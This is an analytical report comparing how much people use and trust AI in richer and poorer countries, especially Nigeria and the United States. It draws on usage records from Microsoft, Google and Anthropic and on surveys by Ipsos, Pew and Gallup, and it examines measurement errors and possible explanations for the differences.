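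Google grouped countries into fifths by conversations per person and did not publish exact rates. North America, Europe and Australia are mostly in the top fifth. The United Arab Emirates is also near the top, and Brazil is in the top two fifths. India is in the second-lowest fifth, and most of sub-Saharan Africa is in the bottom two. The highest fifth has 11% of the population covered and 30% of conversations, while the lowest has 17% of the population and only 2% of conversations. People in the highest fifth have roughly 20 times as many conversations each as people in the lowest.

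Google published two different accounts of AI use within about six months. Its January article put AI use at 74% in emerging markets and 40% in the United States. In July, *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) reported that use per person "closely mirrors a country's relative level of wealth". The 74% covers only people who were online, while the July rates divide conversations by the whole population.

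Rich countries also produce a disproportionate share of the traffic to ChatGPT's website. The World Bank found that middle-income countries, which have about three quarters of the world's people, produced just over 40% of the traffic in April 2025, with Brazil and India among the largest sources. Low-income countries produced less than 1%.

### How closely does use follow income?

All the main records show a strong tendency for richer countries to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between Microsoft's estimates of AI use and gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of a country's annual output divided by its population.

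With Google's slope of 0.9, a country ten times as rich as another would have about eight times as many conversations per person. Iscenko and colleagues cite a slope of 0.7 for Claude, which would make the difference about fivefold. Both slopes are averages across countries. They don't show that higher income causes people to use AI, because richer countries also have better internet access, more office jobs and more schooling.

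The relation between GDP per capita and AI use may not be the same at every level of income. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* divides the countries in Anthropic's data into three groups of 38. The slope is 0.76 in the poorest group, 0.44 in the middle group (which includes Brazil, Mexico and South Africa) and 0.63 in the richest. The paper interprets the middle figure as a sign that these countries use AI more than their wealth predicts. But a flatter slope only shows that the richer countries in the group are less far ahead of the poorer ones, not that the group as a whole uses AI more than expected.

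Some countries are far from the trend. In early 2026, Microsoft put use in Jordan at 29.7%, almost the same as Italy's 30.2%, even though Italy's GDP per person is nearly nine times as high. South Africa (23.1%) was slightly ahead of Japan (22.5%). The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are far above the trend, while the United States and Denmark are below it. Google's study also found that several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East had high use for their income.

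Microsoft and Google disagree most about some of these middle-income countries. Microsoft puts Brazil slightly above the world average and Türkiye slightly below, while Google puts Brazil in the top 40% and Türkiye near the top. Google's records include phones, so Microsoft may be missing many people in both countries who use AI mainly on a phone. Google also counts conversations, so a smaller number of very active users could also explain its higher rankings.

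Internet access explains only part of the link between income and AI use. When Iscenko and colleagues counted conversations per internet user instead of per person, the figure for sub-Saharan Africa nearly tripled but remained below the figures for richer regions. They also found little connection between AI use and the enthusiasm or concern about AI reported in national surveys.

### Is use growing faster where it is low?

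Use can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one while the gap between them still widens. If use doubles from 5% to 10% in the poor country and rises from 30% to 40% in the rich one, the gap grows from 25 to 30 percentage points.

Microsoft's records show AI use growing slightly faster in rich countries than in poorer ones, even in relative terms. Microsoft divides the world into the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South (mostly poorer ones). Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, use grew by about a fifth in the North, from 22.9% to 27.5%, and by slightly less in the South, from 13.1% to 15.4%.

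The pattern changed in the next quarter, when use grew slightly faster in the South than in the North. 凤凰网 reported that use rose from 15.4% to 16.2% in the South and from 27.5% to 28.8% in the North, which are relative increases of 5.2% and 4.7%. The gap still widened, from 12.1 percentage points to 12.6. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

| Country | Rise in percentage points, first half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Relative growth |
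|---|---|---|
| India | 3.4 | 24% |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 22% |
| United States | 5.0 | 19% |
| United Arab Emirates | 10.7 | 18% |
| Nigeria | 1.4 | 16% |

Growth was slower in Nigeria than in the United States by either measure, though the Nigerian figure is again the regional average. Relative growth was fastest in South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%), and twelve of the fifteen fastest-growing countries were in Asia. Microsoft attributes much of this to improvements in how AI handles Asian languages. South Korea and Japan are rich countries, so a low starting point was not the only reason for rapid growth.

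*Global Inequality in AI*, a compilation of figures from other sources, puts growth in AI use in poor countries at about four times the rate in rich countries. Such a large ratio is plausible where a product is new, since going from one user in 1,000 people to four is a fourfold rise. But the gap between rich and poor countries could still be widening. The figure is also second-hand, so it deserves less weight than Microsoft's published series.

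Google searches show strong interest in AI in some countries where its use is low. In early 2026, AI accounted for an unusually large share of searches in India, Bangladesh, Kenya and Ethiopia, and a small share in Japan and Western Europe. These figures cover only people who use Google, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may have little reason to search for information about AI.

### What people in poorer countries use AI for

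Conversation records can also show what people do with AI. Google's software summarises each conversation and sorts the summaries by subject. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations, such as whether they were for work, education or personal use.

Iscenko and colleagues found that education makes up about 21% of Gemini conversations worldwide and a larger share in developing countries. In richer countries, more of the conversations are about household tasks such as budgeting and comparing products. These results fit the Google survey, in which Nigerian AI users were about twice as likely as American ones to have used AI for learning or schoolwork.

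Work also makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, especially in Africa, although the link with income is weak. Expensive mobile data may discourage people there from chatting with an AI for fun. Another possible reason is that Google's study leaves out the company's business products. Axios' *Google* reported that the company keeps no logs for Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace. If companies in rich countries buy more of these products, the study misses more work use there.

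People in one country can use AI less for work than people in another, even if work makes up a larger share of their use. Suppose people in one country have 100 conversations each, of which 12 are for work, and people in another have 20, of which 4 are for work. Work's share is higher in the second country (20% against 12%), but people in the first have three times as many work conversations. Google's results follow this pattern, with the most work conversations per person in rich countries.

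Programming is probably even more concentrated in rich countries. Software developers often use Gemini through its API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and most of the European Union are in the top fifth for API requests per person. But Google records the location of the server rather than the user, so requests from a chatbot for Mexicans count as American if it runs on a server in Texas.

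### How errors affect the comparison between Nigeria and the United States

Several errors probably make the American lead look too large. Records from a single company leave out people who use its competitors instead, so Claude's figures understate Nigerian use if Nigerians are more likely than Americans to choose another chatbot. Google's adjustment for market share reduces this problem, and Microsoft largely avoids it by counting visits to many services.

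Microsoft has more trouble measuring AI use on phones and shared devices. If four students in Lagos share a laptop, Microsoft's records may count them as one user. Its estimate is also too low if Nigerians use AI on their phones more than their general web traffic suggests. Microsoft's list includes Meta's AI website, but Windows records don't capture use of Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on a phone.

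The choice of age group also favours the United States. Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who make up about a fifth of Americans aged 15 and over but only a small share of Nigerians. If none of these older Americans used AI, the American rate in late 2025 would fall from 28% to about 22%, still more than twice the Nigerian rate.

Virtual private networks (VPNs) make a person appear to be in another country. A Nigerian who connects through an American server, for example, is counted in the United States instead of Nigeria. VPNs can raise or lower a country's figure, but they more likely raise the American one, because people in countries that block AI products probably often connect through American servers.

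Blocked services otherwise matter little for this comparison, since both Nigerians and Americans can use the main chatbots, but they matter more for world averages. Google leaves China out of its comparisons, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

When subscriptions are too expensive for local users, people use AI less, and a low figure reflects that accurately. But the figure is too low if people switch to a free product that the records miss. Subscription prices can't fully explain the relation between use and income in Google's data, because it also held for free services alone.

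Other errors make the American lead look too small. Microsoft assumes that people who use AI on phones resemble people who use it on computers. In Nigeria, computer owners are probably richer and better educated than people who have only a phone, so the assumption would exaggerate AI use there. Microsoft also never sets its measure of computer access below 10%, which raises its estimates for the countries with the fewest computers. Conversation records that leave out business software also probably miss more use in the United States than in Nigeria.

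Gallup's 2026 survey suggests these errors can make Microsoft's estimates much too high or much too low. Microsoft's 63% for Singapore is plausible, since Gallup found that 79% of adults there had ever used AI and 46% used it daily. But in Malawi, Gallup found that only 3% had ever used AI, while Microsoft's regional average is 10.9%. In China, Gallup found 35% using AI daily, more than twice Microsoft's 16.4% for any use. The list of services that Misra and colleagues published doesn't include Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot.

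Microsoft's figure for the United States is also low compared with surveys. If 40% to 50% of Americans used a chatbot or similar tool in late 2025, Microsoft missed between 29% and 43% of them. If it missed the same proportion of Nigerian users, about 13% to 16% of Nigerians used AI. To match even the lower American figure of 40%, Nigeria would need more than four times as many users as Microsoft estimated. Heavy phone use could account for part of that difference, but there is no evidence in the records that it accounts for all of it.

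Microsoft's figure for Brazil would need a smaller correction to match the American 40%. Microsoft would have to be missing 57% of Brazilian users, about the same proportion it seems to miss in China. Google's finding of high use in Brazil makes an error of that size more believable there than in Nigeria. Still, the Google survey puts Brazil clearly ahead of the United States, and none of these usage records does.

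## Do people in developing countries trust AI more?

In the Google survey, an average of 77% of respondents in the six developing countries trusted AI to give accurate information, compared with 55% in the fifteen high-income countries. Surveys that include people who are not online also find that Americans are unusually worried about AI. But the one best suited to this comparison finds little difference in excitement about AI between developing and rich countries as groups.

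Trust in AI can mean several things. Someone may believe a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule but not let it file their tax return, and may also think the company behind it is careless. Ipsos asked separate questions about AI's accuracy, letting it handle tasks, the companies and governments that oversee it, and people's excitement and concern.

### Trust in AI's accuracy

In Question 7, respondents rated how much they trust an AI tool "to give you accurate information". In Nigeria, 94% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", as did 86% in India, 78% in South Africa and 56% in Argentina. The figure was 41% in the United States, 38% in Canada and 34% in France.

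The contrast is sharper for strong trust. Forty-nine percent of Nigerians and 45% of Indians trusted AI's accuracy a great deal, compared with 3% of Americans.

The table gives the results for all 21 countries, sorted by trust in accuracy. The first three columns of figures combine "a great deal" and "a fair amount", and the next two combine "total" and "a lot of" confidence. The last column gives the share who were more excited than concerned.

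| Country | Accuracy | Personal tasks | Professional tasks | Technology companies | Own government | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 94% | 89% | 92% | 73% | 37% | 80% |
| United Arab Emirates | 87% | 72% | 76% | 64% | 78% | 71% |
| India | 86% | 81% | 81% | 64% | 58% | 69% |
| Brazil | 79% | 75% | 74% | 45% | 29% | 61% |
| South Korea | 79% | 73% | 72% | 36% | 27% | 65% |
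| South Africa | 78% | 63% | 72% | 58% | 28% | 65% |
| Singapore | 77% | 62% | 63% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Mexico | 70% | 58% | 63% | 43% | 27% | 69% |
| Spain | 63% | 42% | 42% | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Argentina | 56% | 39% | 41% | 34% | 20% | 58% |
| Poland | 56% | 40% | 39% | 26% | 16% | 56% |
| Australia | 54% | 43% | 43% | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Ireland | 53% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 19% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 40% | 42% | 29% | 19% | 45% |
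| Belgium | 49% | 38% | 37% | 19% | 13% | 47% |
| Italy | 48% | 34% | 36% | 32% | 17% | 50% |
| Japan | 48% | 43% | 44% | 18% | 8% | 44% |
| Germany | 47% | 35% | 38% | 21% | 16% | 47% |
| United States | 41% | 25% | 26% | 13% | 7% | 33% |
| Canada | 38% | 29% | 27% | 19% | 16% | 34% |
| France | 34% | 29% | 29% | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| Average, six developing countries | 77% | 68% | 71% | 53% | 33% | 67% |
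| Average, fifteen high-income countries | 55% | 43% | 44% | 28% | 22% | 49% |

### Letting AI handle tasks

Questions 8 and 9 asked how much people would trust AI to handle personal and professional tasks for them. In Nigeria, 89% would trust it with personal tasks and 92% with professional ones. In the United States, the figures were 25% and 26%.

In most countries, fewer people trusted AI with tasks than trusted its information. The share who trusted AI with personal tasks was lower than the share who trusted its accuracy by 16 points in the United States and 17 in Argentina, but by only 5 in Nigeria and India. Argentines were slightly less willing to hand tasks to AI than people in the average high-income country.

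Ipsos did not name any tasks, so one respondent might have imagined booking a restaurant and another paying bills. The questions were also hypothetical, and a Nigerian who said that AI could handle their work may never have used it for anything more than drafting a letter.

### Confidence in companies and governments

In Question 12, Ipsos asked respondents how much confidence they had in technology companies and in their own government "to oversee the development of AI in the best interest of the public". In Nigeria, 73% had total or a lot of confidence in technology companies, and 37% had that much in their government. In the United States, the figures were 13% and 7%.

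Many Nigerians therefore trust AI and the companies that make it, but not the government that would regulate them. South Africans were similar, with 58% confident in companies and 28% in their government. In India, the figures were close, at 64% and 58%.

The gap in confidence between developing and high-income countries is much smaller for governments (11 points) than for companies (25 points). The United Arab Emirates, where 78% were confident in their government, raises the high-income average for governments from 18% to 22%.

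Globally, 74% of respondents expressed confidence in technology companies, but this includes the 39% who had only "some". That was the middle of five answers, so respondents could have chosen it to express doubt as easily as approval. Excluding it lowers the global figure to 35% and Japan's from 74% to 18%.

Counting "some" confidence as trust also changes the results for governments. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that, on average, 54% of people trust their own government to regulate AI. That is more than double the 25% in the Google survey who had total or a lot of confidence, but close to the 57% when those with "some" confidence are included.

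### Excitement and concern

In the survey, 80% of Nigerians and 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks (question 10). These figures include people who were "mostly excited" but somewhat concerned. In Nigeria, 44% of respondents gave this mixed answer and 36% were simply excited, so more than half of the excited Nigerians also had concerns. Another 32% of Americans and 5% of Nigerians were concerned without saying they were excited at all.

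Despite their excitement about AI, people in the developing countries were more likely to think it would destroy humanity. On average, about 30% of them said this was "very" or "extremely" likely by 2050, compared with 19% in the high-income countries. The figure was 46% in India and 18% in the United States. Some of these answers may reflect a general tendency to call things likely, since 52% of Indians also predicted that AI would create abundance, compared with 12% of Americans.

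Another question let respondents choose up to three emotions to describe how they felt about AI in five years' time. In France, 48% of people chose "distrusting", as did 36% in the United States, but only 4% in India and 3% in Nigeria did. Argentina was again closer to the rich countries, at 26%. A habit of agreeing with survey questions can't easily explain these differences, since the list contained both positive and negative emotions.

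### Questions with only two answers

Some questions made respondents choose between two statements, "even if neither is exactly right". The table shows four of them, numbered as in the survey. The third column leaves out Americans who gave no answer.

| Statement chosen | US, published | US, among those who answered | Nigeria | Average, developing countries | Average, high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
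| Fostering advances through AI innovation matters more than protecting industries through regulation (16) | 53% | 55% | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Technology companies are introducing AI responsibly (17) | 36% | 38% | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| AI at work will create jobs and help workers (26) | 29% | 30% | 73% | 59% | 46% |
| I would share more information with technology companies in return for helpful products (35) | 26% | 27% | 83% | 67% | 47% |

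On these questions, the percentages of Americans who chose each of the two answers add up to between 94% and 97%, while in other countries they add up to about 100%. Rounding could explain a gap of one percentage point, but not six. The most likely explanation is that only Americans could skip a question.

Skipped answers have little effect on the comparison with Nigeria. Even if every American who skipped question 17 had called the companies responsible, the American figure would have risen only from 36% to 42%. Skipping matters more when comparing countries with similar results. Canada appears slightly more critical than the United States, with 59% calling the companies irresponsible against 58%, but the American figure is 62% among those who answered.

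The lack of an "unsure" option probably matters more. When Ipsos asked whether people's governments were using AI well and offered "don't know", 32% of Canadians chose it, as did 31% of Americans and 6% of Nigerians. Canadians who were just as unsure about technology companies had to choose a statement anyway. If they chose more or less at random, they pulled the Canadian result towards 50%, an effect that can make countries look more alike than they are. For example, if 80% of the people with a view choose one statement, but a fifth of the sample has no view and guesses, the published figure would be 74%.

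The format also changes Japan's position. Only 18% of Japanese respondents had strong confidence in technology companies, 55 points fewer than in Nigeria. But 67% said the companies were introducing AI responsibly, only 10 points fewer than in Nigeria. Much of the gap on question 12 seems to come from how strongly people expressed confidence rather than whether they leaned towards trusting the companies.

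Answers to Question 16 hardly differ between rich and developing countries, because India and South Africa leaned towards regulation. Answers to Question 35 differ more clearly, but the question measures willingness to give up data in exchange for a useful assistant. A person could accept that exchange while suspecting that the company will misuse the data.

### Other international studies

A 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar difference. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This 18-point gap is close to the 22-point gap on accuracy in the Google survey, although the study grouped countries differently and asked about trust in AI systems generally.

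The Melbourne study also found that optimism was the dominant emotion in emerging economies and worry in many advanced ones. Overall, 68% of people were optimistic and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. People who felt both had to lean one way or the other in question 10 of the Google survey.

In Ipsos's own AI Monitor, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI and to think that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Asia includes some of the world's richest countries, so this pattern only partly supports a link with national income.

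The AI Monitor found the opposite pattern for household income, at least for one benefit of AI. 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54% of workers in low-income households. The enthusiasm in poorer countries therefore need not come from their poorer residents. This would be hard to test with the AI Monitor's data because its respondents in India, for example, are mostly urban and better-off.

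### Does the difference survive when surveys include people offline?

The best test comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which asked people in early 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Pew's samples were nationally representative, and it interviewed people face to face in all six developing countries in the Google survey. Unlike Ipsos, Pew let respondents say they were equally excited and concerned.

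The table compares the two surveys. The high-income average covers the eleven rich countries that appear in both.

| Country | More excited, Pew | Equally both, Pew | More concerned, Pew | No answer, Pew | More excited, Google survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 36% | 24% | 20% | 80% |
| South Africa | 18% | 42% | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| India | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% | 69% |
| Argentina | 13% | 41% | 39% | 6% | 58% |
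| Mexico | 13% | 47% | 35% | 6% | 69% |
| Brazil | 10% | 37% | 48% | 5% | 61% |
| Average, six developing countries | 15% | 40% | 33% | 12% | 67% |
| Average, eleven high-income countries | 15% | 46% | 38% | 2% | 46% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% | 33% |

In Pew's results, the average share of people excited about AI was the same in rich and developing countries. Concern was only about 5 points lower in the developing countries, and part of that difference comes from people who gave no answer. In the Google survey, excitement was 21 points higher in the developing countries than in the same eleven rich countries.

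The option to answer "equally" could hide a difference, because people who lean slightly towards excitement can choose it. But the gap is also small among people who took a side. On average, 33% of them were more excited in the developing countries, compared with 29% in the rich ones.

Sampling probably explains much of the disagreement between the two surveys. Pew Research Center found that people with less education and those who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Online surveys tend to miss such people, especially in India and Nigeria. The surveys also took place some months apart, and a question about AI's increased use in daily life may raise different worries than a question about AI in general.

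Pew's survey also found a difference between Nigeria and the United States. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about a quarter of Nigerians and a fifth of Indians. Brazil is the main exception. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey, even though 61% were more excited than concerned in Google's.

Internet access can be used to make a rough lower estimate of trust among all Nigerian adults. If 49% of them are online, 94% of those online trust AI's accuracy, and nobody offline does, then 46% of all Nigerian adults trust it, compared with 41% of Americans. The same calculation gives 36% for strong confidence in technology companies, compared with 13% of Americans. Confidence among online Nigerians would have to be about 27%, instead of 73%, for the national figure to fall to 13%. Counting everyone offline as lacking trust is a strict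 assumption, however, because a person who has never heard of AI neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Gallup's 2026 survey found more positive feelings about AI than Pew did. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. According to Gault, the three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Egypt and Palestine are not rich countries, and the Google survey covered neither.

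The six other rich Western countries in the survey, such as Canada and the Netherlands, were also among the most worried. Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but Pew found that concern was about as common in South Africa (30%) as in Germany (29%).

Some of Gallup's results describe only people who know about AI. In 25 countries, most of them expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to benefit their country. In Malawi, such results can describe only about one adult in eight, because so few people there know about AI. Even a survey that includes people who are offline can't measure their opinion of AI if they have never heard of it.

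Gallup defined trust much as question 7 of the Google survey did, as trust in AI to provide accurate information. It found that daily users were generally more trusting, though Begeek reported that 68% of daily users in the United States said they were worried.

Lippert reported that Pew's later survey of 37 countries, from 2026, also found concerns about AI to be "especially widespread in high-income countries." But it found that more people worldwide expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, whereas respondents in the Google survey were evenly split over whether AI at work would help or hurt workers.

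### Rich countries with high trust

Some of the most trusting countries in the Google survey are rich. The United Arab Emirates (87%), South Korea (79%) and Singapore (77%) had higher trust in AI's accuracy than Mexico and Argentina. Without these three, the average for high-income countries falls from 55% to 48%.

The Emirates and Singapore were also the only countries where more people had strong confidence in their government than in technology companies. Stanford HAI likewise reports that trust in government to regulate AI was highest in Singapore, at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%.

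Online sampling does not fully explain these positive attitudes. Begeek reported that people in Singapore were among the more optimistic in Gallup's survey. In Pew's survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, a smaller share than in any of the six developing countries.

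## Why do people in richer and poorer countries see AI differently?

Expectations about jobs are the best-supported explanation of why Nigerians welcome AI more than Americans do, but they don't explain attitudes in every country. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, yet they are also among the least concerned about AI overall. Google's explanation is that using AI makes people optimistic. Even if that were entirely correct, it would account for less than half of the gap in excitement between Nigeria and the United States.

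The explanations are hard to separate because favourable answers tend to go together. Across the 21 countries in the Google survey, the share of people who are more excited than concerned correlates at about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match) with confidence in technology companies, 0.87 with use of generative AI, 0.84 with how much people say they know about AI, and 0.80 with the belief that AI will help workers. Any of these could look like the cause if examined alone. Online panels that attract enthusiasts in poorer countries would raise all of these measures at once.

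### Does using AI make people optimistic?

Google found that AI users are more excited about AI than non-users, and wrote, "Familiarity with AI continues to create optimism." But the difference may exist because people who already like AI are more willing to try it, and many American non-users do seem uninterested. The Next Web (2026) reports that 51% of adults don't use chatbots, and that 60% of those non-users cite a lack of interest.

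Differences in AI use, though, predict less than half of the gap in excitement between richer and poorer countries, so most of it must exist between people who use AI to a similar extent. In the survey as a whole, 69% of users and 29% of non-users are excited. If those rates held in every country, 63% of people would be excited in Nigeria, where 84% of respondents had used generative AI, and 45% in the United States, where 40% had. The predicted gap is therefore 18 points, while the real one is 47 (80% against 33%). Treating heavy users as a separate group raises the predicted gap only to about 21 points. Between the six developing countries and the fifteen high-income ones, the difference in use predicts about 6 points of an 18-point gap.

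The theory also explains changes over time poorly. On the same assumption, the 14-point rise in average use between 2024 and 2025 should have raised excitement by 5 or 6 points, but excitement fell by 4 points. Perhaps the most enthusiastic people started using AI first and later users were less enthusiastic, but that would mean attitudes were influencing use.

American opinion of AI has not improved as chatbot use has grown since 2024. In 2026, 40% of U.S. adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026).

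Gallup uses the term "Paradox of the Worried West" for a similar pattern, in which people in several rich Western countries use AI a lot but still worry about it. In the United States, 68% of daily users are worried. Gil (2026) called this pattern "the burden of being early adopters" in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*, but Singaporeans use AI even more and are among the more optimistic.

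The 68% figure shows that people can use AI every day and still worry. But using AI might reduce worry if a larger share of less frequent users worry, such as 80%. In Gallup's results as a whole, frequent users worried less. Diego-Rosell told Gault that "the biggest unanswered question is causality". An experiment could answer it by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for some months, then comparing how much the two halves worry.

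### Do hopes and fears about jobs explain the difference?

In the Ipsos survey, 73% of Nigerians said AI at work would create jobs and help workers, compared with 29% of Americans. Countries where more people gave this answer also tended to have more people who were excited about AI. The correlation is 0.80, rising to 0.93 when Japan is excluded.

Japan is the clearest exception. There, 69% of people chose the hopeful answer, more than anywhere except Nigeria, but only 44% were more excited than concerned about AI and 42% had used generative AI. Few Japanese people could be basing this hope on experience, because only 10% said AI was already making them faster or more efficient at work, compared with 46% of Nigerians. Fear for jobs doesn't seem to be what keeps Japanese people from using AI, perhaps because the country's shrinking workforce makes automation less threatening.

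Only 45% of South Africans expected AI to help workers, and 56% thought most affected workers would be unable to adapt, almost the same as the 57% of Americans who thought so. Yet 65% of South Africans were more excited than concerned about AI, and 70% had used generative AI.

Pew's 2026 survey provides a check on these answers from outside the online panels. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported that a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference, and 25% were not sure. The table shows Pew's results on job losses beside answers from the Google survey. The Pew results come from the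 TechSpot article and from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН.

| Country | AI will help workers, Google survey | More excited than concerned, Google survey | AI will lead to fewer jobs, Pew 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 73% | 80% | 26% |
| South Korea | 63% | 65% | 76% |
| Australia | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| France | 42% | 43% | 60% |
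| United Kingdom | 38% | 45% | 61% |
| Canada | 32% | 34% | 61% |
| United States | 29% | 33% | 71% |

The contrast between Nigeria and the United States is about as large in Pew's survey (45 points) as in Google's (44 points), so it doesn't depend on who answers online surveys. But Pew found much less hope among Nigerians. Only 27% expected more jobs, while 26% expected fewer and nearly half chose neither. Ipsos gave respondents no way to say they were unsure, and its hopeful answer also mentioned "new ways of working". Someone who expected fewer but better jobs could have chosen that answer, which may be why so many South Koreans were hopeful in the Ipsos survey and gloomy in Pew's.

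Within many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people were also more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries are more pessimistic because they expect AI to replace mostly office workers. Better-educated people in poorer countries hold more of the office jobs there, so their greater pessimism is consistent with this explanation.

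Americans seem to worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. A much larger share of adults, 71%, expect fewer jobs in the country, although the two questions cover different periods. That share was 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center, so Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs while using AI more.

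In all 37 countries, including the developing ones, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, АПН reported. Pakistanis were the most likely to expect a narrower gap, at 24%. South Koreans were the most likely to expect a wider one, at 54%, followed by Australians (52%) and Americans (46%).

South Korea is therefore at or near the top on both fears, but its people are still positive about AI overall. АПН lists South Korea, Nigeria, Ghana, Israel and Bangladesh as countries where more people in Pew's survey were excited than concerned. TechSpot names only Israel, possibly because it left out leads too small to be statistically reliable. By either account, people can expect AI to eliminate jobs and widen inequality without opposing it overall.

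### Is AI more welcome where teachers and doctors are scarce?

A chatbot is worth more to people who have no better source of advice. A parent who lives a day's journey from a clinic may welcome an AI's rough diagnosis, which someone with a family doctor would ignore. GZERO Media (2026) makes this argument more generally, linking optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring growth and "expand access to opportunities".

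If scarcity were the main reason, the gap in excitement between rich and developing countries should be widest for uses such as diagnosis and tutoring, and narrowest for uses such as making pictures. The table shows the share of people who were "extremely" or "very" excited about six of the uses Ipsos asked about in question 18. Only half of each country's sample rated each use, so small differences mean little.

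| Use of AI | Nigeria | United States | Average, developing countries | Average, high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 69% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| Virtual therapists | 63% | 10% | 45% | 22% |
| Personal tutors or homework helpers | 76% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Web search | 87% | 28% | 64% | 39% |
| Making images, audio and video | 79% | 17% | 59% | 32% |
| Support for small businesses | 82% | 19% | 57% | 29% |

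The results don't fit the argument about a scarcity of doctors and teachers well. Medical diagnosis has the smallest gap in the table, both between the two countries and between the two groups. Nigerians were more excited about AI that makes pictures than about AI that diagnoses illness. The gap for tutors is large, but no larger than the gap for pictures. Support for small businesses has one of the largest gaps, which fits GZERO Media's argument about opportunity better than the scarcity argument.

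The ways people use AI also give only limited support to the scarcity explanation. Among AI users, 80% of Nigerians had asked for advice on a personal or professional problem, compared with 27% of Americans. But the American figure was unusually low. The share was 68% in South Korea, 56% in Japan and 55% in France, where people have far more professionals to turn to than Nigerians do. And while 79% of Nigerians thought AI would improve teaching, so did 67% of Singaporeans and 66% of the Japanese, whose countries have some of the world's strongest school systems.

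A fairer test of the scarcity explanation would compare people in the same country who do and don't have a doctor or a good school nearby. The Google survey doesn't allow this comparison because Ipsos didn't ask about access to professionals. Scarcity may still matter to the people who experience it most, many of whom were not in the sample because they are offline.

### Are age, the national mood or trust in institutions responsible?

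GZERO Media mentions Nigeria's very young population in describing the country's optimism about AI. Age matters in some countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *Concern and excitement about AI* that older adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited.

Young Americans, however, are no longer more positive about AI than older Americans. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, about the same as among people over 65. Only about one in ten were more excited, compared with 25% of Nigerians of all ages in Pew's international survey. A younger population would therefore not make the US less worried. The finding also counts against Google's theory about use, because young people are generally the heaviest users. Young people account for growing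 concern in other countries too, including Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

People's views of AI may also reflect how they feel about life in general. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that this may be partly why negative feelings about AI are so common in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. People who are already worried or stressed may feel the same way about AI, though Gallup's data can't separate their feelings about AI from their feelings about life. The idea fits Palestine better than Nigeria, where widespread poverty has not made people gloomy about AI.

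Gault also points out that Americans have recently heard many warnings from AI companies' staff that the technology could end all life. Those warnings may have deepened American worry in 2026, but they can't explain the gap in the Google survey, which Ipsos carried out in autumn 2025. Few Americans in the survey expected extinction, with 18% considering the destruction of humanity by 2050 very or extremely likely, compared with 23% of Nigerians.

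Trust in institutions is a better supported explanation, since excitement about AI correlates closely with confidence in technology companies. But Ipsos asked about confidence in the companies' oversight of AI, so the questions about confidence and excitement partly measure the same attitude. Confidence in governments has a weaker correlation with excitement, about 0.7, and it can't explain the level of excitement in Nigeria, where far fewer people trust the government than the companies.

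Pew Research Center has also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In the United States, 44% trusted their country to do so, compared with a median of 55% across 25 countries, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. But Pew reported that the American figure was 54% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats. This trust seems to depend partly on which party governs, so it may be a poor measure of how people view AI itself.

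### Do people who know less about AI welcome it more?

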